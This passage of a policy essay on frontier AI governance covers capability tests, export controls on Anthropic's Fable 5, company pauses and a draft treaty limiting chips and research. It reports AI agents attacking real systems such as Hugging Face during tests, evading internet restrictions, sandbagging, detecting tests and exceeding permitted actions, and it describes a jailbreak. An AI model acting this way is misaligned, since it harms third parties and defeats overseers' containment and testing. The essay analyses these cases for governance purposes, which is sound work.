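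These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to deceive, and are not evidence that it sandbagged on the company's cyber tests. A model that was hiding its abilities would be unlikely to score 100% on ExploitBench. Sandbagging is a greater concern when a test finds no dangerous capability, because the monitors might not detect that the model had held back.

Results from tests of good behaviour also depend on the situation. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Later that month, however, the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both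 findings may be correct, since the simulations offered different opportunities for misbehaviour, but a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

### Tests that become too easy

A test can no longer distinguish between the best models once they solve nearly everything in it. In the suite that the AI Security Institute uses to track progress, the longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate how long a task the best models can handle.

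A test that is too easy can still show that a model has crossed a threshold it covers, but not how far past that threshold the model is or how close it is to the next one. The institute is building harder ranges with active defences. Tests on real software, like Irregular's, should remain useful for longer because they do not depend on a fixed set of planted flaws. But somebody has to keep making new tests, and models may improve faster than testers can build them.

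### Harm during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to write exploits. Nobody had released these agents to the public or asked them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the company protected its products better than its experiments. A rule requiring safeguards only before release would have permitted the experiment.

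The AI Security Institute had a similar problem. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions, including attacks on real people and organisations, by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during an evaluation. OpenAI said two of the 19 involved its model. The institute knew of no resulting harm. The testers had named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and listed some they were not. But the testers had also given the agents live internet access, so that the agents could work like human attackers, and had switched off the programs that block harmful cyber requests.

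Those conditions made the test both more realistic and more dangerous. A regulator that requires tests of dangerous capabilities must therefore require developers to contain the models they test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's changes since July. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them with several layers of containment, and has its strongest models try to break out. A model must pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before public release. Constantin estimates that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

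The Hugging Face attack is the clearest evidence that restrictions should apply to development as well as release. It did not cause a catastrophe, but a more capable model that escaped during training could do far more damage before anyone finished a formal test.

### Forecasts before training

Testing for a dangerous capability requires a model that is at least partly trained, so some of the capability already exists when testers find it. A reliable forecast would let a developer prepare safeguards, or decide against the training run, before the capability exists.

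One method is to extend a trend. The AI Security Institute estimates the length of cyber task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. If this length doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches some future level is:

months = doubling time × log₂(future length ÷ present length)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the task length was 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. Reaching it would take 39 months at the eight-month doubling time the institute estimated in November 2025, or 23 months at its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more about six months after Sonnet 4.5's release. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the error in these forecasts, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best cyber model of its time and six tasks are a small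 sample. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially exceed both trends, and the institute cautions that it cannot tell from its evidence when AI will reach any particular threshold.

OpenAI prefers a different measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

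perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct word or fragment a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it 50% would have 2.

A developer could use scaling laws to estimate a model's perplexity before training, which is an advantage over a hacking test. But perplexity does not show whether the model can break into a bank. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that perplexity values are also hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes some of these problems.

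Perplexity, like training compute, is therefore only loosely connected to any specific danger. Tests of hacking are more closely connected, but their results are hard to predict.

Forecasts can still help a developer decide when to test and how large a safety margin to leave. Suppose a company sets its threshold at half the task length it considers dangerous. If progress follows the institute's February trend, the company has 4.7 months between crossing the threshold and reaching the dangerous level. But a jump like the one to Mythos Preview could take a model past both levels in a single training run. A cautious developer would therefore test repeatedly during the run and isolate the model from the start instead of waiting for an alarming result.

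## Enforcing rules on models and their developers

A developer may still want to sell a model that crosses a capability threshold, so a capability rule works only if someone can enforce it. European and American laws give officials some power over the largest AI companies, mostly to demand information. The most forceful intervention so far used export law instead, and took one of the world's most capable models offline for everyone in June 2026.

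### What the main laws require

Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, training compute mostly determines which developers are covered, and capability or risk mostly determines what they must do. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design.

| Law | Main developers covered | Main duties | Penalties and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with the most advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; power to have a model restricted or withdrawn |
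| SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

None of these laws bans developers from creating any specific capability. SB 53 leaves each company to set its own capability thresholds, and California can penalise a company that breaks its own framework. This makes companies' promises enforceable but also gives them a reason to promise less. A company may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

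The penalties also differ greatly. For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the maximum under EU law is at least 3%. The European Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which would cost a large company far more than SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty.

EU law applies to foreign companies only if they offer their models in Europe. It exempts AI used solely for military or national security purposes.

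### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating certain companies rather than certain models. The rules might cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. Regulators would supervise how each company runs its whole business, much as banking supervisors examine a bank and not just its individual loans.

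This approach avoids some of the problems with counting training compute. Regulators would not have to decide how to count post-training, or whether several smaller models together exceed a threshold. They could also examine company-wide practices, such as how the company protects its weights and supervises the AI agents it runs internally. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good argument for such supervision because it happened during a test, before any release.

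SB 53 already does this in part, since its main duties depend on revenue as well as compute. But a spending or revenue threshold exempts small companies and universities, which produce most biological models. It could also miss a company that cheaply distils a dangerous ability from a larger developer's model. Supervising large companies therefore works best for dangers that appear first in frontier models, and it cannot replace controls on the small models that worry biosecurity researchers.

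### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version.

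The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, but calls the breadth of the order against Anthropic unprecedented.

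| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order that invites developers to show new models to the government before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A company called Legion Legaltech sues the government over the order |
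| 26 June | The government lets more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The letter restricted only foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 had been available for three days and was then offline for almost three weeks.

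Access returned in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which cleared Mythos 5 for a list of institutions and their foreign employees but did not mention Fable 5. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the technique that had worried the government, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CyberScoop expects the classifier to make Fable 5 harder to use for defensive security work.

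According to TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs*, the government also got Anthropic to agree to look for security risks, report malicious activity to officials, and work with them on procedures for future releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

OpenAI had received no such letter, but it delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to approved partners. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI objected to this kind of government access process becoming the long-term default.

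### How little evidence the public saw

The letter gave almost no reasons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the security concern. Gizmodo notes that it did not mention cybersecurity.

Most of what is known about the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company says Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same demonstration.

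If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers very little they could not already get. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the outcome, and the government published no comparable evidence for its side.

Questioned in Congress in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, refused to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of the model's risks. Asked whether his bureau had made that assessment, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, that centre later tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This finding makes the order harder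 to explain, though the centre might have judged the safeguards strong overall and still worried about one gap.

The government and Anthropic also disagree about what happened before the letter. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's response to the government's concerns for the export controls. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports a similar account from the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said Anthropic refused to withdraw a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic describes the order as a misunderstanding and says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

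Secrecy matters more here because the government was already in dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reports speculation that the June order also targeted the company. No direct evidence supports this, but without published reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment.

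The best argument for this procedure is that it is fast. If a released model could help thousands of people attack hospitals or banks, waiting for a public consultation would be reckless. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that sets clear rules and relies on technical evidence. A statute could allow an immediate order and still require officials to publish their reasons soon afterwards.

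It would also have to define how serious a jailbreak must be. Anthropic says no company can currently prevent every jailbreak, so treating any narrow one as grounds for a recall would stop almost all new releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is developing a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
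- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's evidence is correct, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. The scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about, although the companies drafting it also sell the models it would be used to assess.

### Whether using a model is an export

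The legal basis for the order is uncertain. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's question releases the model. The user sends a prompt and receives text, but never sees the weights or source code. The bureau has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules and said that potential access to technology is not a release.

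The government could reply that access lets a rival copy part of a model through distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code (the form of a program that a computer runs), even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter's restrictions applied to people from every country.

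The government would have a much stronger case that giving a foreigner the weights is an export, because the weights and the model's design together are the working model. But the specific category for controlling weights was to come from the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which the bureau has since repealed.

The November 2026 rule on renting chips avoids part of this problem, because it requires a licence to ship the chips and a shipment is plainly an export. When a foreigner uses Fable 5 on a server in the United States, nothing comparable leaves the country. The lawsuit of 23 June challenged the government's interpretation, but the government lifted the order a week later, so a court may never rule on that interpretation.

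Officials still rely on this power despite doubts about its legality. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the procedure in the June executive order. That order is officially voluntary and invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before a release. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, thinks the Fable 5 case shows that it is mandatory in practice.

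The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because officials can track goods by serial number. The Fable 5 case is evidence against the broad version of this claim, because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled or monitored and disabled the model within hours. The claim is much stronger for models whose weights people have already downloaded, since no company can switch off all the copies.

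### Controls on data, algorithms and specialised models

Export law may suit specialised military models better than general-purpose ones. According to a 2026 study by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, international export rules can treat an AI model as "software" or "technology", but usually control it only if it is closely connected to a controlled product.

Software qualifies if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled product. Technology, which can include training data, qualifies if it is "required" for the product to reach its controlled level of performance. A basic learning algorithm would rarely qualify because it has so many uses, but a model trained to guide a particular missile would be much more likely to. Labelling data for such a purpose also leaves evidence of the developer's intent, and many arms manufacturers commission their own datasets,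 which makes those datasets easier to classify.

These rules therefore apply to some small military models that fall below compute thresholds. Other rules cover unlisted items intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in countries under a United Nations arms embargo.

Enforcement is harder because a developer can send a model abroad over the internet without going through customs. Investigators may need to examine a company's computers to prove a violation, and some researchers do not know that the rules apply to them. The rules generally exempt information in the public domain, so a developer who publishes a model may escape a control that would apply to a private sale, even though publication gives the model to far more people.

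SIPRI suggests that governments publish clearer guidance and name the uses that should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons. Governments could also add specific AI technologies to the international control lists. These changes would help honest exporters more than they would hinder an army that trains its own models, since that army doesn't need to import them.

### Company promises and pauses

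Companies can also restrain themselves, and in 2026 some did. But that February, Anthropic weakened its best-known promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). There is some logic to this, because if one developer pauses and an equally capable rival continues, the dangerous model still arrives at about the same time. That is a reason for rules that bind every leading developer. The change also shows that a single company's pledge offers little protection when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

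OpenAI stopped work several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it paused other training of its most capable models after an agent evaded internet restrictions during a training run, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

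These pauses are good evidence that a company can interrupt development when it finds a danger, even at great expense, but weaker evidence that voluntary restraint will be enough. OpenAI acted after its agents had misbehaved. It alone decided how long to wait and which safeguards it needed before resuming, and no outsider could have required it to continue the pause.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

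1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor that assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

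The first layer covers training as well as release, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to a timetable on 3 December. They promised to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of that month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim for the board committees to meet by then. Unless the auditors publish their findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the controls work.

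Existing law might make some of these promises enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised safeguards it did not have could be guilty of deception. However, the company would be punished only for the false claim, and it could avoid punishment by promising less.

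### Developers beyond the reach of these rules

Rules on developers work best on companies that operate openly in the country that makes the rules, and this is their greatest weakness. Developers who work in secret do not publish safety frameworks or invite auditors. A government that builds a dangerous model for its own military can exempt itself from the rules. Whistleblowers may expose a secret project, but only if someone inside objects and is willing to take the risk.

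Foreign developers are a more immediate problem. The June order stopped Canadians from using Fable 5 but had no effect on the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the disputed exploit. TechCentral quotes Isaac Harris, director of the Frontier Security Institute, asking how the United States will handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. The US government could ban American companies from offering these models, but criminals could still download any with published weights.

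Rules are hardest to enforce on models that people have already downloaded, because governments cannot recall the copies. Rules on developers therefore have to take effect before a model is published.

Supporters of these rules can reply that chip limits have the opposite gap, because export controls do not restrict the American companies that built Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. McGuire complains that policy toward other countries is inconsistent too, since the government blocked Canadians from using an American model while loopholes let China get the chips used to make such models.

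## Limiting chips and research together

An international agreement could in principle bind both the American companies that export controls don't restrict and the foreign developers that American law doesn't apply to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. The draft would limit both AI chips and AI research in every member country.

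They aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want the restrictions to last until researchers know how to build such a system safely, which could take decades.

### What the draft would restrict

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors from the United States and China must approve |
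| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or working together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Monitored or prohibited |

These limits are low. Training on three H100s would reach the lower threshold in about 100 days. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about three times the upper threshold, and the DNA model Evo 2 used about twice that threshold. They count 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They set the limit below the compute used to train the best models of the time because better methods will let developers do more with the same compute. People could still run existing models, including those behind ChatGPT.

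The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would manage inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. Member countries would have 120 days to list their larger chip clusters and bring them into monitored sites. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and countries outside the agreement could not buy them.

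### Why the authors use compute

Scher and colleagues "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system" rather than on compute. Their difficulty is that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can calculate the compute in advance.

Proponents of limiting both chips and research want to act before training because a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Governments would then have to monitor every chip that could run the model, not only the clusters large enough to train it. The model might also help its owners find better training methods, which would weaken the limits on hardware.

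In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) give a second reason. They propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a compute threshold. They reject capability tests as the trigger because a test can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. They would still use a broad set of tests to adjust the threshold. If a new model reached a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, regulators would lower the threshold.

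Because the ban limits compute, it would stop many harmless training runs. Scher and colleagues accept this because they believe that a single superintelligent system could kill everyone. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that there will be plenty of warning about dangerous systems, has much less reason to accept a limit this strict.

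### Why chip limits alone would not last

The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, these chips would need about five years to reach the upper threshold:

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) = 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 5 years

Scher and colleagues calculate that a prohibited run on undeclared chips would take two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. They call such a run "somewhat impractical", which seems fair on either estimate.

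The same 16 chips are a more serious problem for the limit on further training. They could perform 10²³ operations in about six months under the first set of assumptions, or in 73 days under the paper's own. Somebody could therefore download a strong open-weight model and secretly give it a prohibited amount of extra training. This matters because reasoning models get much of their ability from this kind of training.

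Better methods would also gradually defeat the limit on chips. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an estimate near the low end of the published range. The time it takes for one H100 to do what 16 could do at the start is:

log 16 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5 years

To keep the same protection, inspectors would then have to monitor single chips. If progress were a factor of 10 a year, this would be necessary after 1.2 years. If progress continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

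This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips. Research limits could be useful without stopping all progress. If they reduced the annual factor from 3 to 1.3, for example, one H100 would need about 10.6 years to match the original 16.

The paper gives two further reasons to limit research as well as chips. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, and by one estimate the transformer alone saved nearly two years' worth of compute. Researchers might also find a way to build AI that needs few chips from the start, and then a limit on chips would not prevent superintelligence.

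### How research limits would work

The draft divides restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research if they let officials monitor it. They could not do "prohibited" research, and member countries could not fund it, teach it or publish it. The restrictions would apply to four subjects:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
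- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, or for evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted subjects, track where they work now, and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden work. Whistleblowers could report violations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

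Inspectors would also check approved training runs for evidence of secret research. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an official list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that somebody had broken the rules.

These checks would probably work well against universities and companies that publish their results, but less well against a small team that a government wanted to hide. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, found that researchers could have developed half of the innovations he studied with eight H100s. The agreement would let any group keep twice that many without inspection, so inspectors would rarely find the research by tracking hardware and would depend mostly on people to report it.

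### Checking what chips are doing

Inspectors would have a better chance of enforcing the rules on training, but they would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments could look for smaller sites through sales records, police investigations and interviews with the engineers who build data centres.

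At a declared site, a check might work as follows:

1. The operator declares what the chips are computing.
2. Inspectors compare the declaration with the site's power use, heat and network traffic.
3. They rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results.
4. If they still cannot rule out prohibited work, the operator must switch off the chips.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, combines visits with remote monitoring. It has over 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, which shows that countries will sometimes accept constant monitoring. Seals are useful for uranium because they can show that nobody has moved a container, but a chip can switch from permitted to prohibited work without any visible change. On-chip controls might eventually detect such a switch remotely, but they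 still need years of development.

Training spread across a hidden network of small sites would be the hardest to catch. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days takes about 290 H100s, which a developer could divide among 19 sites with no more than 16 each. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, so this network would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it. Scattered groups have already trained one model, Covenant-72B, over ordinary internet connections. A ban on research into such methods cannot remove the methods already published.

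The paper also suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips at declared sites, so that they are fast enough for inference but too slow for training. Training methods like Covenant-72B's would make this limit less effective.

Checking how people use existing models is harder still. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not substantially help anyone build superintelligence. That judgement already looks dated, because *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, existing models could carry out prohibited research in a data centre that trains nothing. Inspectors would have to check what the models were working on, which would mean reading a lot of private and commercial material.

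### Specialised military systems

The draft restricts work that brings superintelligence closer, so it would allow most specialised military systems, such as a drone trained to recognise tanks. Anyone could do a training run below 10²² FLOP without reporting it. The flight controller of the racing drone Swift took less than 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, so an army could use 10,000 times as much compute without reporting it. The draft also encourages work on robots for specific tasks, and does not exclude weapons.

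A larger military model would be harder to train legally. Between the two thresholds, an army would have to show its code and training data to inspectors from both the United States and China, and neither army would willingly show its rival how it identifies targets. The technical body could exempt a specialised run it considered safe, but either government could veto the exemption. An army would therefore have a strong reason to stay below 10²² FLOP, which is enough for many kinds of target recognition and flight.

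Armies could also keep the general-purpose models they already have. The Chinese military could keep running DeepSeek-V3 and adapt it without approval, as long as the extra training took less than 10²² FLOP.

The limit on chip clusters might cause armies more trouble than the authors intended. By Gupta and Reddie's ratio, about 230 drones with one Jetson Orin each have more computing power than 16 H200s. The draft counts AI chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, so on a literal reading a warehouse holding that many drones would need international monitoring. The authors say their definitions need more work, and a real treaty would probably exempt small boards like the Orin.

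Military data centres are another weak point. The draft allows less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites to persuade governments to join, but those sites would be an obvious place for a government to train a prohibited model in secret.

The agreement would thus do little to reduce the danger from drone swarms and target-finding systems. It could do more about future general-purpose models that plan campaigns or attack computer networks, since developers would probably need more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train them.

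### Letting tests decide

Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a filter, with tests deciding what follows, is a less restrictive design. The proposals differ in how they combine the two measures:

| Proposal | What compute decides | What tests decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Which runs to prohibit and which need approval | Whether to pause an approved run |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | When to stop training | When to change the compute threshold |
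| Heim and Koessler | Which models to examine | Which further safeguards a developer needs, and whether it must pause |

Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model for scientific research. The MIRI draft would prohibit the training run. Heim and Koessler's design would allow it but require the company to notify the government, protect the model against theft, and test it during and after training. If the tests showed no serious danger, the company could release the model and the public would benefit.

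This design does far less damage to useful work, but it depends on the tests. Models can hide their abilities or cause harm before testing is complete. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that OpenAI released it although outside testers could not say whether it was safe. Rodriguez is arguing for a slowdown, but her example shows that this design also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. If the developer may proceed, a dangerous model could be released, but if it must stop, the design could become almost as strict as a compute ban.

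The choice between the designs depends mainly on how much warning people will get. If dangerous abilities appear gradually and tests find them early, governments can wait for evidence and ban much less. If one training run could produce an uncontrollable system, a test at the end of that run would come too late.

A conditional treaty could fall between the two. Countries could agree now to declare their large clusters and share test results, and commit in advance to a pause if a model crossed a defined threshold. Scher and colleagues also propose building up their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. Sceptical governments would find a conditional pause easier to accept because it would restrict them little unless the danger appeared. But the model that triggered the pause would already exist, so the treaty would also need rules on who could run it.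 The leading country would also be tempted to dispute the test result.

### Free inquiry and concentrated power

A ban on research restricts ideas as well as dangerous acts. Someone could be punished for publishing a cheaper way to train models, even if she wanted to save electricity or help a poor university. The officials who enforced the ban could also change its boundaries, so researchers, unsure what would be legal the next year, might avoid whole subjects.

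The history of such bans partly supports these worries. Scher and colleagues cite American arms-export rules, which restricted private work on cryptography until 1996, as a precedent for their proposal. A critic could cite the same rules as a warning, because encryption now protects ordinary banking and shopping. American law also treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that law violates freedom of speech.

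Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that AI improves through both hardware and algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They also point to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists themselves agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments. They expect their restrictions to have a negligible effect outside AI, but concede that the rules might have to be fairly broad within it.

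This reply is reasonable for anyone who accepts that the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. However, the restrictions would also affect safety research. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train each model in their study of removing biological knowledge. Under the draft, they would have needed either approval from both American and Chinese inspectors or a special exemption.

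The monitoring system could also give governments dangerous powers. The United States and China would know where almost all large AI clusters were and who had the skills to improve AI. Either country could block a modest training run anywhere in the member countries. An official might refuse approval to a political opponent, or use interviews to intimidate researchers. The American government quickly stopped Fable 5 by order without publishing its evidence, and the draft would create similar powers internationally.

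One reply is that the current course is more dangerous, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. Governments already track sensitive exports and inspect nuclear plants, and a treaty could limit their powers through shared control and public reporting.

That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. The new powers would exist from the agreement's first day, but the concentration of power they are supposed to prevent might never happen. The proposed safeguards also depend heavily on the two governments that would hold those powers. Independent courts and a fixed expiry date would offer better protection, though an expiry date would conflict with the goal of a halt that can last decades.

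### Cheating and refusal

A government that expects its rival to cheat has a strong reason to cheat as well. Cheating could give it a decisive military advantage, and it could hide the evidence in a guarded building. Nuclear treaties are only partly reassuring. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues say a treaty on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure.

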